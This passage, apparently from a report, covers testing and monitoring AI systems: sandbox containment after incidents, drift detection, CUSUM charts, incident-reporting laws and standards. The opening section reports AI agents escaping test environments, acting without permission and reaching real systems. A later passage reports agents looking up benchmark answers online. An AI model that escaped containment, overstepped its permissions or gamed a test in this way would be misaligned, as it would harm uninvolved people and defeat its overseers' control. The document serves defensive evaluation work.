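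A test environment accidentally gave Meta's models access to real systems, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). The article does not say what was affected, how long detection took or what Meta changed. Pan and colleagues cite disclosures by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. They see several failures at once in such cases: an agent finds a way out, does not stop at the boundary and acts without permission, while the people running the test oversee it too loosely.

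### Securing the test environment

On 12 November 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test what AI can do in cyberattacks and defence. It is aimed at tests in which an agent can run code or use networks and passwords, or in which testers have switched off the model's safeguards. Its main recommendations address weaknesses that the summer's incidents exposed.

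*Threat modelling* means working out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. Besides the usual question of how an outsider could get into a system, testers have to consider how the agent could get out. Suppose the airline tests a security agent on a copy of its booking system. If the copy can still send emails, the agent could contact real passengers whom nobody meant to involve. The airline should therefore check the copy's actual connections as well as those listed in the plan.

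*Short-lived credentials* limit how long an agent can use a password or access key. If the airline's test keys expire after an hour, a key that leaks on Monday morning is useless by the afternoon, even if nobody notices the leak for weeks. But an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the keys should also open as few systems as possible, and staff should be able to cancel them immediately.

*Rehearsed shutdown* means practising how to isolate the system and stop the test. If only one engineer knows how to use the stop button, there may be nobody to stop the test when that engineer is away. The airline could start a harmless but forbidden action without warning its staff and measure how long they take to notice it and cut the connection. OpenAI's experience suggests that the plan should also specify who may restart a test and what they must understand first. Claims Journal reports that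 OpenAI now aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

Finally, the guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's while giving it no more authority than an untrusted account. Software that the agent cannot override must then enforce the limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such control, a program that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape from a test. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The program can only block attempts it detects, so it works best as a second barrier behind a closed internet connection.

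The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had already advised organisations in July to give agents more autonomy only as evidence of their safety grows. That advice is hard to follow in a test of maximum ability, which has to show what a model can do with few restrictions. Testers therefore need the strongest containment when they know least about the model.

### The dispute over online testing

Security companies have traditionally cut their test environments off from the internet so that dangerous software can't escape. Some now want to give AI models controlled access to it. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues that testers have to get as close as possible to the threat they want to measure. A sealed test may underestimate a model that works by searching for information, combining services and trying another approach when one fails. If a developer then releases the model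 with weak safeguards, it could put many more people at risk than the test would have. Irregular sells such tests, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but other security experts also worry that isolation hides what models can do.

The main objection is that an online test exposes people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face, unlike a company that hires penetration testers, had not consented to an attack. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne told reporters that there may be victims nobody knows about, which fits Anthropic's finding that the organisations it contacted had noticed nothing. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, replies that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". Such testing is a reason to improve controls, but it does not show that deliberate online tests would be safe.

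In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations as a precaution. How much a test loses without live access depends on what it is meant to measure. A programming task may need only a stored copy of some software, but a test of whether an agent can book a flight needs a website that changes its prices, rejects bad entries and sometimes stops working. Copies of websites go out of date and rarely react as realistically. The GAIA benchmark relies on web searches, so offline testers would have to replace the live results with stored ones. The agent would then no longer face unfamiliar pages or hidden instructions from real attackers.

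The suspension also makes it harder to study the problem that led to it. A model that submits a false tip on a copy of a police website may be careless, or it may have noticed that the site is fake. On the real site, the same action would be much stronger evidence of carelessness, but it could waste detectives' time. If developers stop testing on live websites altogether, some of these failures will first appear when customers use the product.

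Testers could compromise between a sealed test and the open internet. They could let an agent reach only websites whose owners have agreed to take part, much as companies agree to a penetration test. They could also let it read live pages but hold back every form, message and purchase until a person approves it. The first option leaves out most of the internet, and the second is slow and changes the agent's task. Both depend on the kind of barrier that failed in 2026, so testers would have to attack the barrier before trusting it.

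It would also help to separate tests of what a model can do from tests of how a finished product behaves. Measuring a model's full ability to attack requires weak safeguards, which is a strong reason to keep that test offline. An online test of a product can leave its safeguards on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it disclosed in July, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production safeguards would have recognised the incident as unsafe. Both companies reached these conclusions after the event. They could check them by replaying the recorded actions through the safeguards offline, and then test, on websites whose owners have consented, whether the safeguards also stop new actions.

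## Monitoring and retesting after release

Pan and colleagues treat test results as valid evidence only while a system and the conditions around it stay much the same. The conditions around the airline's refund agent change after release, when customers start asking about a new route and the payment company changes the format of its replies.

Vela and colleagues examined 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields and found that performance declined over time in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites this figure but warns that it is not an estimate of how many products will get worse. Each operator has to find out whether its own system does.

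### Changed inputs and changed answers

Engineers call such changes *drift* and distinguish two main kinds. In *data drift*, the inputs change but the right response to each one does not. If the share of messages in Portuguese rises from 2% to 10%, the airline can see this in its logs without knowing whether any answer was correct. Data drift is a reason for more testing, but it is not in itself a failure, because the agent may still answer the messages correctly.

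*Concept drift* occurs when the correct response to the same input changes. If the airline shortens its refund period from 90 days to 60, customers' messages look the same as before, but an agent that still applies the old rule will pay refunds that the new rule forbids. This appears in the records as a rising failure rate with stable inputs, but only if someone checks the answers against the new rule.

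Operators can also send the system a fixed set of requests with known answers every day to detect a changed model or a broken tool. When the policy changes, someone has to update the expected answers, or an agent that still follows the old policy will keep passing.

### A risk score for US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration gives more than 5 million patients a score that estimates their risk of dying or going to hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to the records of successive years and looked at the 10% of patients with the highest scores. The last column and the 2018 precision are calculated from the published rates.

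| Year of score | High-risk patients who died or went to hospital | All patients who did | Share of these cases that the score flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18.3% | 3.8% | 48% |
| 2018 | 18.4% | 3.9% | 47% |
| 2019 | 15.7% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 2020 | 14.3% | 3.0% | 48% |

The agency introduced this version in January 2019, so only the fall from 15.7% to 14.3% clearly happened while the version was in use. That fall corresponds to about 7,100 more false alarms.

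The score flagged about half of the cases in every year. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of high-risk patients who died or went to hospital fell by 22%, almost entirely because the share among all patients fell by 21%. Someone who monitored only the high-risk patients would mistake this for the algorithm becoming worse at recognising patients at risk. The decline still matters to a clinic that contacts every high-risk patient, because more of its calls are unnecessary.

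Nineteen of the inputs also shifted markedly, including telehealth use and office visits, mostly during the first year of the pandemic. When the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs they suspected of causing the decline, its performance declined just as much. When inputs and performance change together, operators therefore cannot assume that one caused the other.

### Cumulative-sum charts

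If an airline tests every day whether its AI system's failure rate has risen, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is 79%. In experiments reported in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), repeated testing without a correction produced false alarms far more often than the intended 5%, while methods based on a cumulative sum stayed close to that level.

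A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls slightly with each success. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the rule for monitoring surgeons:

X_new = max(0, X_old + W),

where W = ln(θ₁/θ₀) after a failure and W = ln[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)] after a success. Here θ₀ is the acceptable failure rate and θ₁ is the rate that the operator wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when X exceeds a chosen limit, h. Because the score never falls below zero, a long run of successes cannot hide a later run of failures.

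Suppose the refund agent normally fails in 1% of requests and the airline wants to know if this rises to 3%. Each failure then adds 1.10 to the score and each success subtracts 0.02. At one failure per 100 requests, the score rises to 1.10 and returns to zero before the next failure. At one failure per 33 requests, the successes between failures subtract only 0.65, so the score after each failure is about 0.45 higher than after the previous one. With a limit of 4, the alarm is triggered at the eighth failure, 264 requests after the change, when the score reaches 4.22.

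Real failures do not arrive so evenly. The approximate averages for randomly spaced failures are:

| Limit, h | Requests between false alarms at a 1% failure rate | Requests until an alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 185 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 260 |
| 5 | 22,500 | 335 |

If the airline checks 100 requests a day, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about every four weeks and detects the rise in about two days. A limit of 5 gives a false alarm about every seven months and detects the rise in just over three days. The higher limit seems better here, but an operator whose system's failures injure people might accept more false alarms to detect a rise a day sooner.

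The chart works best for the change it was designed to find. If the failure rate rises only to 1.8%, gains and losses nearly cancel out and the alarm may take a long time to sound. The airline could run a second chart with a lower θ₁, but this would produce more false alarms.

A harder mix of cases can also trigger an alarm. Cordier and colleagues charted the results of 45 surgeons in Lyon and weighted each outcome according to the patient's predicted risk, so a death in a high-risk operation counted for less than one in a routine operation. An airline could similarly expect more failures on bookings that involve two carriers.

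*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a cumulative sum chart to compare a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. In the paper's image-classification example, the chart gave no signal until a new kind of object appeared. The method needs only the forecasts and outcomes, so it suits a buyer who cannot inspect the supplier's model.

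### When correct answers arrive late or never

All of these charts require someone to know whether the system was right. The veterans' agency has to wait 90 days to find out, and an airline may never learn that it overpaid a customer.

NIST examined such problems in three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and in a review of 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of known correct answers, difficulty detecting drift, and the absence of agreed baselines and thresholds for action among the main barriers. Participants also described records scattered across many servers, privacy limits on reading conversations, and too few qualified staff. The report collects expert opinion and does not measure how often these problems occur, but it shows that even specialists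 lack an established method.

Operators use several substitutes for correct answers, including the rate at which staff override the system. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides and excessive alerts as warning signs. As with disengagements in self-driving cars, a falling override rate may only mean that people have stopped checking.

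Operators can also monitor the system's output rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live trial in which the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service for further examination, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the AI's threshold without having to wait to learn who had cancer, and its rate fell to 6.7%. But the women screened varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to see.

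Complaints miss the customers who were overpaid, and one workshop participant told NIST that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

Reviewing a random sample avoids this bias. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has passed as normal, because hospitals report too few adverse events involving medical devices. The airline could add the results of such reviews to its chart, although a small sample will usually miss rare errors.

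A system can also change the outcome needed to check its prediction. For example, a sepsis warning may lead to treatment that prevents the sepsis. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a correction that gives untreated patients more weight. If doctors treat three-quarters of a group, each untreated patient in it counts as four. The hospital first has to study how doctors respond to the system to learn these proportions. The method fails if doctors treat everyone in a group, because there are no untreated patients left to compare. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), relying on patients who received only standard care works best when treatment decisions do not hide the areas where performance has fallen most.

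### From a failure to a repair

Reliability engineers handle failures with a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS. Suppose the airline finds that its agent sometimes pays a refund twice:

1. Staff log the failure with its severity, the agent's version, the tools it called and the number of requests handled.
2. Engineers look for the cause. They find that the agent repeats a payment request when the first reply is slow.
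3. They change the payment software so that it rejects a second request for the same booking.
4. They rerun the failed case, similar cases with other delays, and the ordinary tests. The failed case then stays in the test set.
5. They compare failure rates before and after the repair.

The second step matters because the obvious repair may be wrong. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining a model only after an investigation, since the fault may lie in a scanner or a software update. The airline's model might still retry slow payments after retraining.

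The last step needs more data than operators may expect. Suppose the airline had 12 double payments in 4,000 requests before the repair and five in 4,000 afterwards. The rate fell by more than half, but a repair that had no effect would still produce a result at least that good about 7% of the time. Engineers also tend to intervene after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably be better even without a repair.

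### What to retest after an update

An incident at Anthropic shows how a small change can cause problems that testing misses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server on 5 August 2025. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company investigated after users complained more often, and corrected the routing on 4 September.

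An overall failure rate could easily hide such a fault. If 10% of correctly routed requests fail and 20% of misrouted ones do, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only to 10.08%, and misrouting 16% raises it only to 11.6%. Comparing failure rates by server type would reveal the difference much sooner.

In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting the length of the model's messages. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. A drop of that size is hard to detect. A tester needs about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%.

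Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effect. It also plans to gradually release changes that might make the model less capable.

Experts differ on how much to repeat. Pan and colleagues would retest the parts that a change affects, while *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, wants developers to repeat every pre-release test when they refine a model. Retesting only the affected parts is cheaper, but the Claude Code episode shows that engineers cannot always tell which parts those are. For the refund agent, a reasonable minimum would be:

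| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Prompt | All main tasks and the fixed list of attacks, on every model that uses the prompt |
| Tool | Every task that uses it, its permissions, and its behaviour when it fails or returns bad data |
| Policy document | Questions with new answers, and a sample of those whose answers should stay the same |
| Model version | Everything, including confidence thresholds and repeated runs |
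| Servers or routing | The same requests on the old and new set-up, then quality checks on the live service |

The supplier's tests cannot replace tests where the system is used. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, warns hospitals that a new version's benefits may not carry over to their patients. It also suggests re-evaluating some tools at least once a year, even if nobody has knowingly changed them.

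### Incident reports

Some failures must also be reported to a public authority. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares two state laws that cover developers of the most powerful models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems (Article 73) and for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk (Article 55).

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Applies from |
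|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice December 2027 or August 2028, when the high-risk rules start |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |

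These laws concern serious events. California's definition, for example, includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Even a large number of wrong refunds by an airline would not qualify under any of the four rules.

Public registries accept a wider range of cases, but their entries cannot be turned into failure rates. The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = amount of use × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

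Suppose the number of chatbot entries in a registry doubles in a year in which chatbot use triples. If the share of failures that get reported stays the same, the failure rate has fallen by a third. If that share has halved because journalists have lost interest, the failure rate has risen by a third. Readers cannot tell which has happened from the registry alone. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues note that each database uses its own criteria.

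Mandatory reporting makes the last factor less uncertain but does not supply the first. A report under SB 53 must include the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, but it need not include how much people used the model. US crash reports for automated cars also omit usage. Developers already record requests for billing, so they could include in each report how many requests the affected version handled, without revealing any customer's data.

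## Standards and agreed metrics

An airline that logs every refund request and reviews a sample can estimate how often its AI agent fails, but no published standard sets an acceptable failure rate, so the airline has to decide on one itself. Engineers agree on formulas for measuring how well a program sorts cases into categories and how often hardware fails at random. For most other properties of AI systems, they agree on terms and procedures but have no common measure, and nearly all the pass marks in use come from older industries.

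### Measures, processes and thresholds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write most of the relevant documents. A standard can define a measure, prescribe a process or set a threshold, and many do only one of these.

When a standard *defines a measure*, two testers who follow it get the same number from the same results. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO, 2022) defines accuracy, precision, recall and other measures for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Testers still have to choose among them, because the right measure depends on the use. Among 20,000 admissions, the hospital's sepsis program gave 300 correct warnings and 700 false ones, and missed 100 cases. Its accuracy, the share of admissions it classified correctly, was 96%. A program that never gave a warning would score 98%, since only 2%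 of the patients developed sepsis. Recall, the share of sepsis cases detected, was 75% for the hospital's program and would be zero for a program that never gave a warning.

A standard that *prescribes a process* lists the steps an organisation must take and record. Testers who follow ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO, 2025) identify the risks of an AI system and choose tests to match. An airline that follows every step has tested its AI agent correctly, even if the tests show that the agent gets one refund in ten wrong.

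Some standards also *set a threshold* for passing. In ISO 26262, which covers the electronics in cars, the usual target for the most demanding safety class is fewer than 10 dangerous failures from random hardware faults per billion hours, or 10 FIT. ByteDance's GPUs had about 514 FIT of silent corruption, but the ISO target counts only faults that get past the car's safeguards. If a car's chips had the same corruption rate and the safeguards caught 99% of the faults, about 5 FIT would remain, and the design could pass.

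The table below also includes IEC 60050-192, an international vocabulary of reliability terms, and ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft on the robustness of neural networks. EN 304 223 is an AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications.

| Property | Usual metric | Document that defines it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of tasks completed; for classifiers, accuracy, precision and recall | ISO/IEC TS 4213 for classifiers; no standard for agents' tasks | None |
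| Reliability | Failures per hour, mile or task; for agents, repeated success | IEC 60050-192 for failure rates; research papers for agents | None for AI software |
| Robustness | Loss of performance when inputs change | Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | None; developers set and justify their own |
| Cybersecurity | Attack success rate | No standard; EN 304 223 prescribes security practices | None |
| Hardware dependability | Failures per billion hours (FIT) | IEC 60050-192 for failure rates; ISO 26262 for dangerous failures in cars | Yes for safety functions in cars; none for data centres |

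The twelve agent metrics of Rabanser and colleagues and NIST's index for its ARIA pilot are research proposals, and no standard requires them.

### Standards that define measures

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, which lists and defines the properties that buyers and testers should consider. It adds six properties to the model for ordinary software, according to *ISO/IEC 25059* on the software architecture site arc42. It also changes the definition of functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A contract for an AI agent therefore has to state how many wrong refunds the buyer will accept, whereas in ordinary software a single wrong refund is a defect. The model also treats robustness as a part of reliability, so a buyer who sees a "reliability" rating should ask what it includes.

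The measures are taking longer to agree on than the terms. The current edition of 25059 dates from 2023, and ISO has closed the vote on the draft of the next one. The new edition of ISO/IEC 25058, the companion document that contains the measures, is still only a working group's draft. ISO is also extending 4213 to programs that predict quantities, group similar items or make recommendations. The 4213 draft, registered in May 2026, does not cover agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

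Part 2 of the robustness series ISO/IEC 24029, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined range. Part 3 covers statistical tests, which can explore many more conditions but prove nothing about untested inputs. In the draft of part 3, ISO (2025) describes five kinds of measure, including the drop in performance when testers alter the inputs.

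The draft distinguishes difficult inputs within the operating envelope from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, a noisy room is within the envelope and an Austrian speaker is outside it. A different mix of users can also change the score of the same recogniser. If the software correctly recognises 95% of sentences from men and 85% from women, it scores 90% when half of the speakers are men but 87% when only a fifth are.

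Under the draft, developers choose thresholds during design, justify them in writing and use the same thresholds to check the system in service. They must test disturbances both singly and in combination, and retest the network if they move it to hardware that calculates less precisely. A developer who sets a low threshold and gives a plausible reason could still comply.

### Standards that prescribe a process

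The 42119 series applies existing software-testing standards to AI. Besides the overview in part 2, ISO (2025) lists part 3 on verification and validation, part 7 on red teaming and part 8 on systems that generate text. According to ISO, part 3 reached the final-draft stage in February 2026, while parts 7 and 8 are much less advanced. ISO intends part 7 to cover how testers identify risks, choose attacks and carry out an exercise. Until part 7 is published, companies that report red-teaming a product can mean very different things.

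The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series deals with functional safety, or preventing equipment from becoming dangerous when it malfunctions. BSI, the British standards body, describes three situations that the series covers. In the restaurant robot, AI might recognise people and trigger the brakes, a simple bumper switch might stop the motors if the AI fails to brake, or engineers might use AI to write the braking software. The series is still in draft, and ISO closed comments on part 3, which contains examples, in April 2026. For now, engineers can use ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report from ISO (2024) that gives guidance on the same three situations.

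Car makers have three further documents:

- ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken. A camera may work exactly as designed and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. Developers look for dangerous situations, including ones they had not thought of, and decide what level of remaining risk is acceptable.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach and that of ISO 26262 to AI components, including their training data.
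- UL 4600, from the US safety organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is safe enough. The third edition dates from 2023.

None of the three sets an acceptable crash rate, so each company has to justify its own. Waymo does this mainly by comparing its cars with human drivers.

ETSI's EN 304 223 sets out 13 security principles that cover an AI system from its design to its retirement, including testing before release. It does not specify a maximum attack success rate, and a maximum would mean little unless the attacker and the attacker's budget were also fixed. Testers first need common terms, and on 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft glossary and classification of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's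 incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. The proof gives a reason to doubt that any security pass mark could be permanent, so a certificate for an AI agent would need at least an expiry date.

### NIST's drafts

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, helps an organisation design its own assessment. Each assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example. The airline could apply the four stages to its refund agent as follows:

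1. *Articulate and organize.* The airline writes down what it needs to know, such as whether the agent pays valid claims without paying forbidden ones.
2. *Define and construct.* It chooses wrong payments and customer effort as its Blocks. Its Events are 400 past cases, a red-teaming exercise and a month in shadow mode, and its Tools include a program that checks the payment records.
3. *Apply and measure.* Staff run the Events and collect the data.
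4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* The agent handles the past cases well, but the red team obtains three forbidden refunds with forged documents. The airline decides to launch the agent only for claims that need no documents.

The framework leaves the final decision to the organisation, which suits an airline with competent testers but is little help to a small shop without any.

The consultant Larry Marks welcomes this flexibility in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). He warns that companies often become good at proving they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Marks would ask what any evaluation left out, especially when a supplier provides the results.

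NIST also wants to contribute to a formal international standard. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the general term, with verification and validation as two types of it. "Testing" is one method of evaluation and requires a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, so interviewing the airline's customers would be evaluation but not testing. NIST does not plan to prescribe methods, because they are changing too quickly and the results depend heavily on where people use the system. In July 2026, NIST still had only an outline of this standard.

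Other drafts deal with particular kinds of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but finds them useful when time, expertise or money is short. In November 2026, it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a system. Comments on this draft are open until 22 February 2027.

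Models may also have seen the answers to a public benchmark, as some agents did when they looked up GAIA's solutions online. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, keeps its test data hidden. NIST invites some organisations to submit data and tasks, and others to submit models. It then runs the models itself and publishes their scores with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). In the first three tasks, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). AITE started with results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks. Hidden data makes comparisons between models fairer, but a hospital would still have to test the highest-scoring model with its own staff and patients.

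The US government has another testing framework that outsiders cannot assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in August the White House finalised voluntary rules for testing the most advanced models but did not publish them. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework contains any thresholds.

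### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider has to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The system must cope with errors and faults, for example through backups, and a system that keeps learning must not reinforce its own mistakes. It must also resist attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum levels for any of these properties. A hospital might read in the instructions that its sepsis program detects 75% of cases, but it could not determine from the Act whether that is enough.

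European standards are supposed to make these requirements more specific. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the necessary standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed to let the most delayed drafts skip a final vote to have them ready by the end of 2026. The lack of standards was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

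The later dates may still leave companies little time. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the revised quality model, is planned for publication on 18 July 2027, less than five months before the first high-risk rules start. If the standards come too late, the Commission can write its own specifications. Companies can also show compliance without a standard, but then they have to persuade the authorities that their own measures and levels are appropriate.

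### Common thresholds or tests for each use?

Supporters of common thresholds can argue that without them, a supplier could choose the measure that makes its product look best, and buyers could not compare products measured in different ways. Authorities also find a limit easier to enforce than a word such as "appropriate". A small clinic may have nobody who can design a test, so a published minimum would protect it more than a flexible framework.

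Thresholds can be set for a narrow use. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the US-based Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) sets a minimum average satisfaction score of 4.2 for chatbots that give general health advice. This target also shows the danger of Goodhart's law, because a chatbot could raise its score by telling worried users that they are fine.

The main argument for context-specific tests is that the same system can pass in one place and fail in another. Suppose an authority required at least 25% of sepsis warnings to be correct. The hospital's program would pass, with 300 correct warnings out of 1,000. Now suppose a second hospital had only 100 sepsis cases among 20,000 admissions, and the program still detected 75% of cases and gave false warnings for the same share of patients without sepsis. It would give 75 correct warnings and about 711 false ones, so only about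 10% would be correct and the program would fail.

An authority could avoid this by setting limits on recall and on the share of healthy patients who trigger a warning, but it would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each detected case. That depends on how many nurses are available to check the warnings. Common definitions and reporting rules therefore seem more achievable for now than common limits. They would at least let the second hospital use the first one's results to work out what to expect.

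### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Aviation authorities in the US and Europe set limits on how often a failure may occur, based on how serious it would be. A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for a major failure with milder effects.

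The strictest limit is based on accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours.

IEC 61508, the basic standard for industrial safety equipment, defines four levels of safety performance. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest allows less than one in 100 million hours.

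Engineers calculate such rates from the records of individual parts and the way the parts back each other up, rather than by running the finished machine. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or 34 years with 10,000 machines running day and night. If two pumps each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This holds only if the failures are unrelated, but the neural networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained made related errors.

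The calculation also covers only random faults in hardware. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, sets no failure rate for software and instead requires more checks as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. At the strictest level, developers have to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and test every decision in that code. A neural network has no line of code for a refund rule, so developers cannot carry out these checks in the same way. The numerical targets also do not account for deliberate attacks.

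The airline could still borrow the method of dividing an overall limit among the causes of failure. Suppose it accepts one wrong refund in 10,000 requests and identifies ten ways one could happen. If the limit is divided equally, each type of failure can occur once in 100,000 requests, and demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 requests without that type of failure. For the most expensive mistakes, it would be cheaper to build a rule into the payment software, such as one that no refund can exceed the fare. Engineers can check that rule with conventional methods, however unpredictable the agent is.
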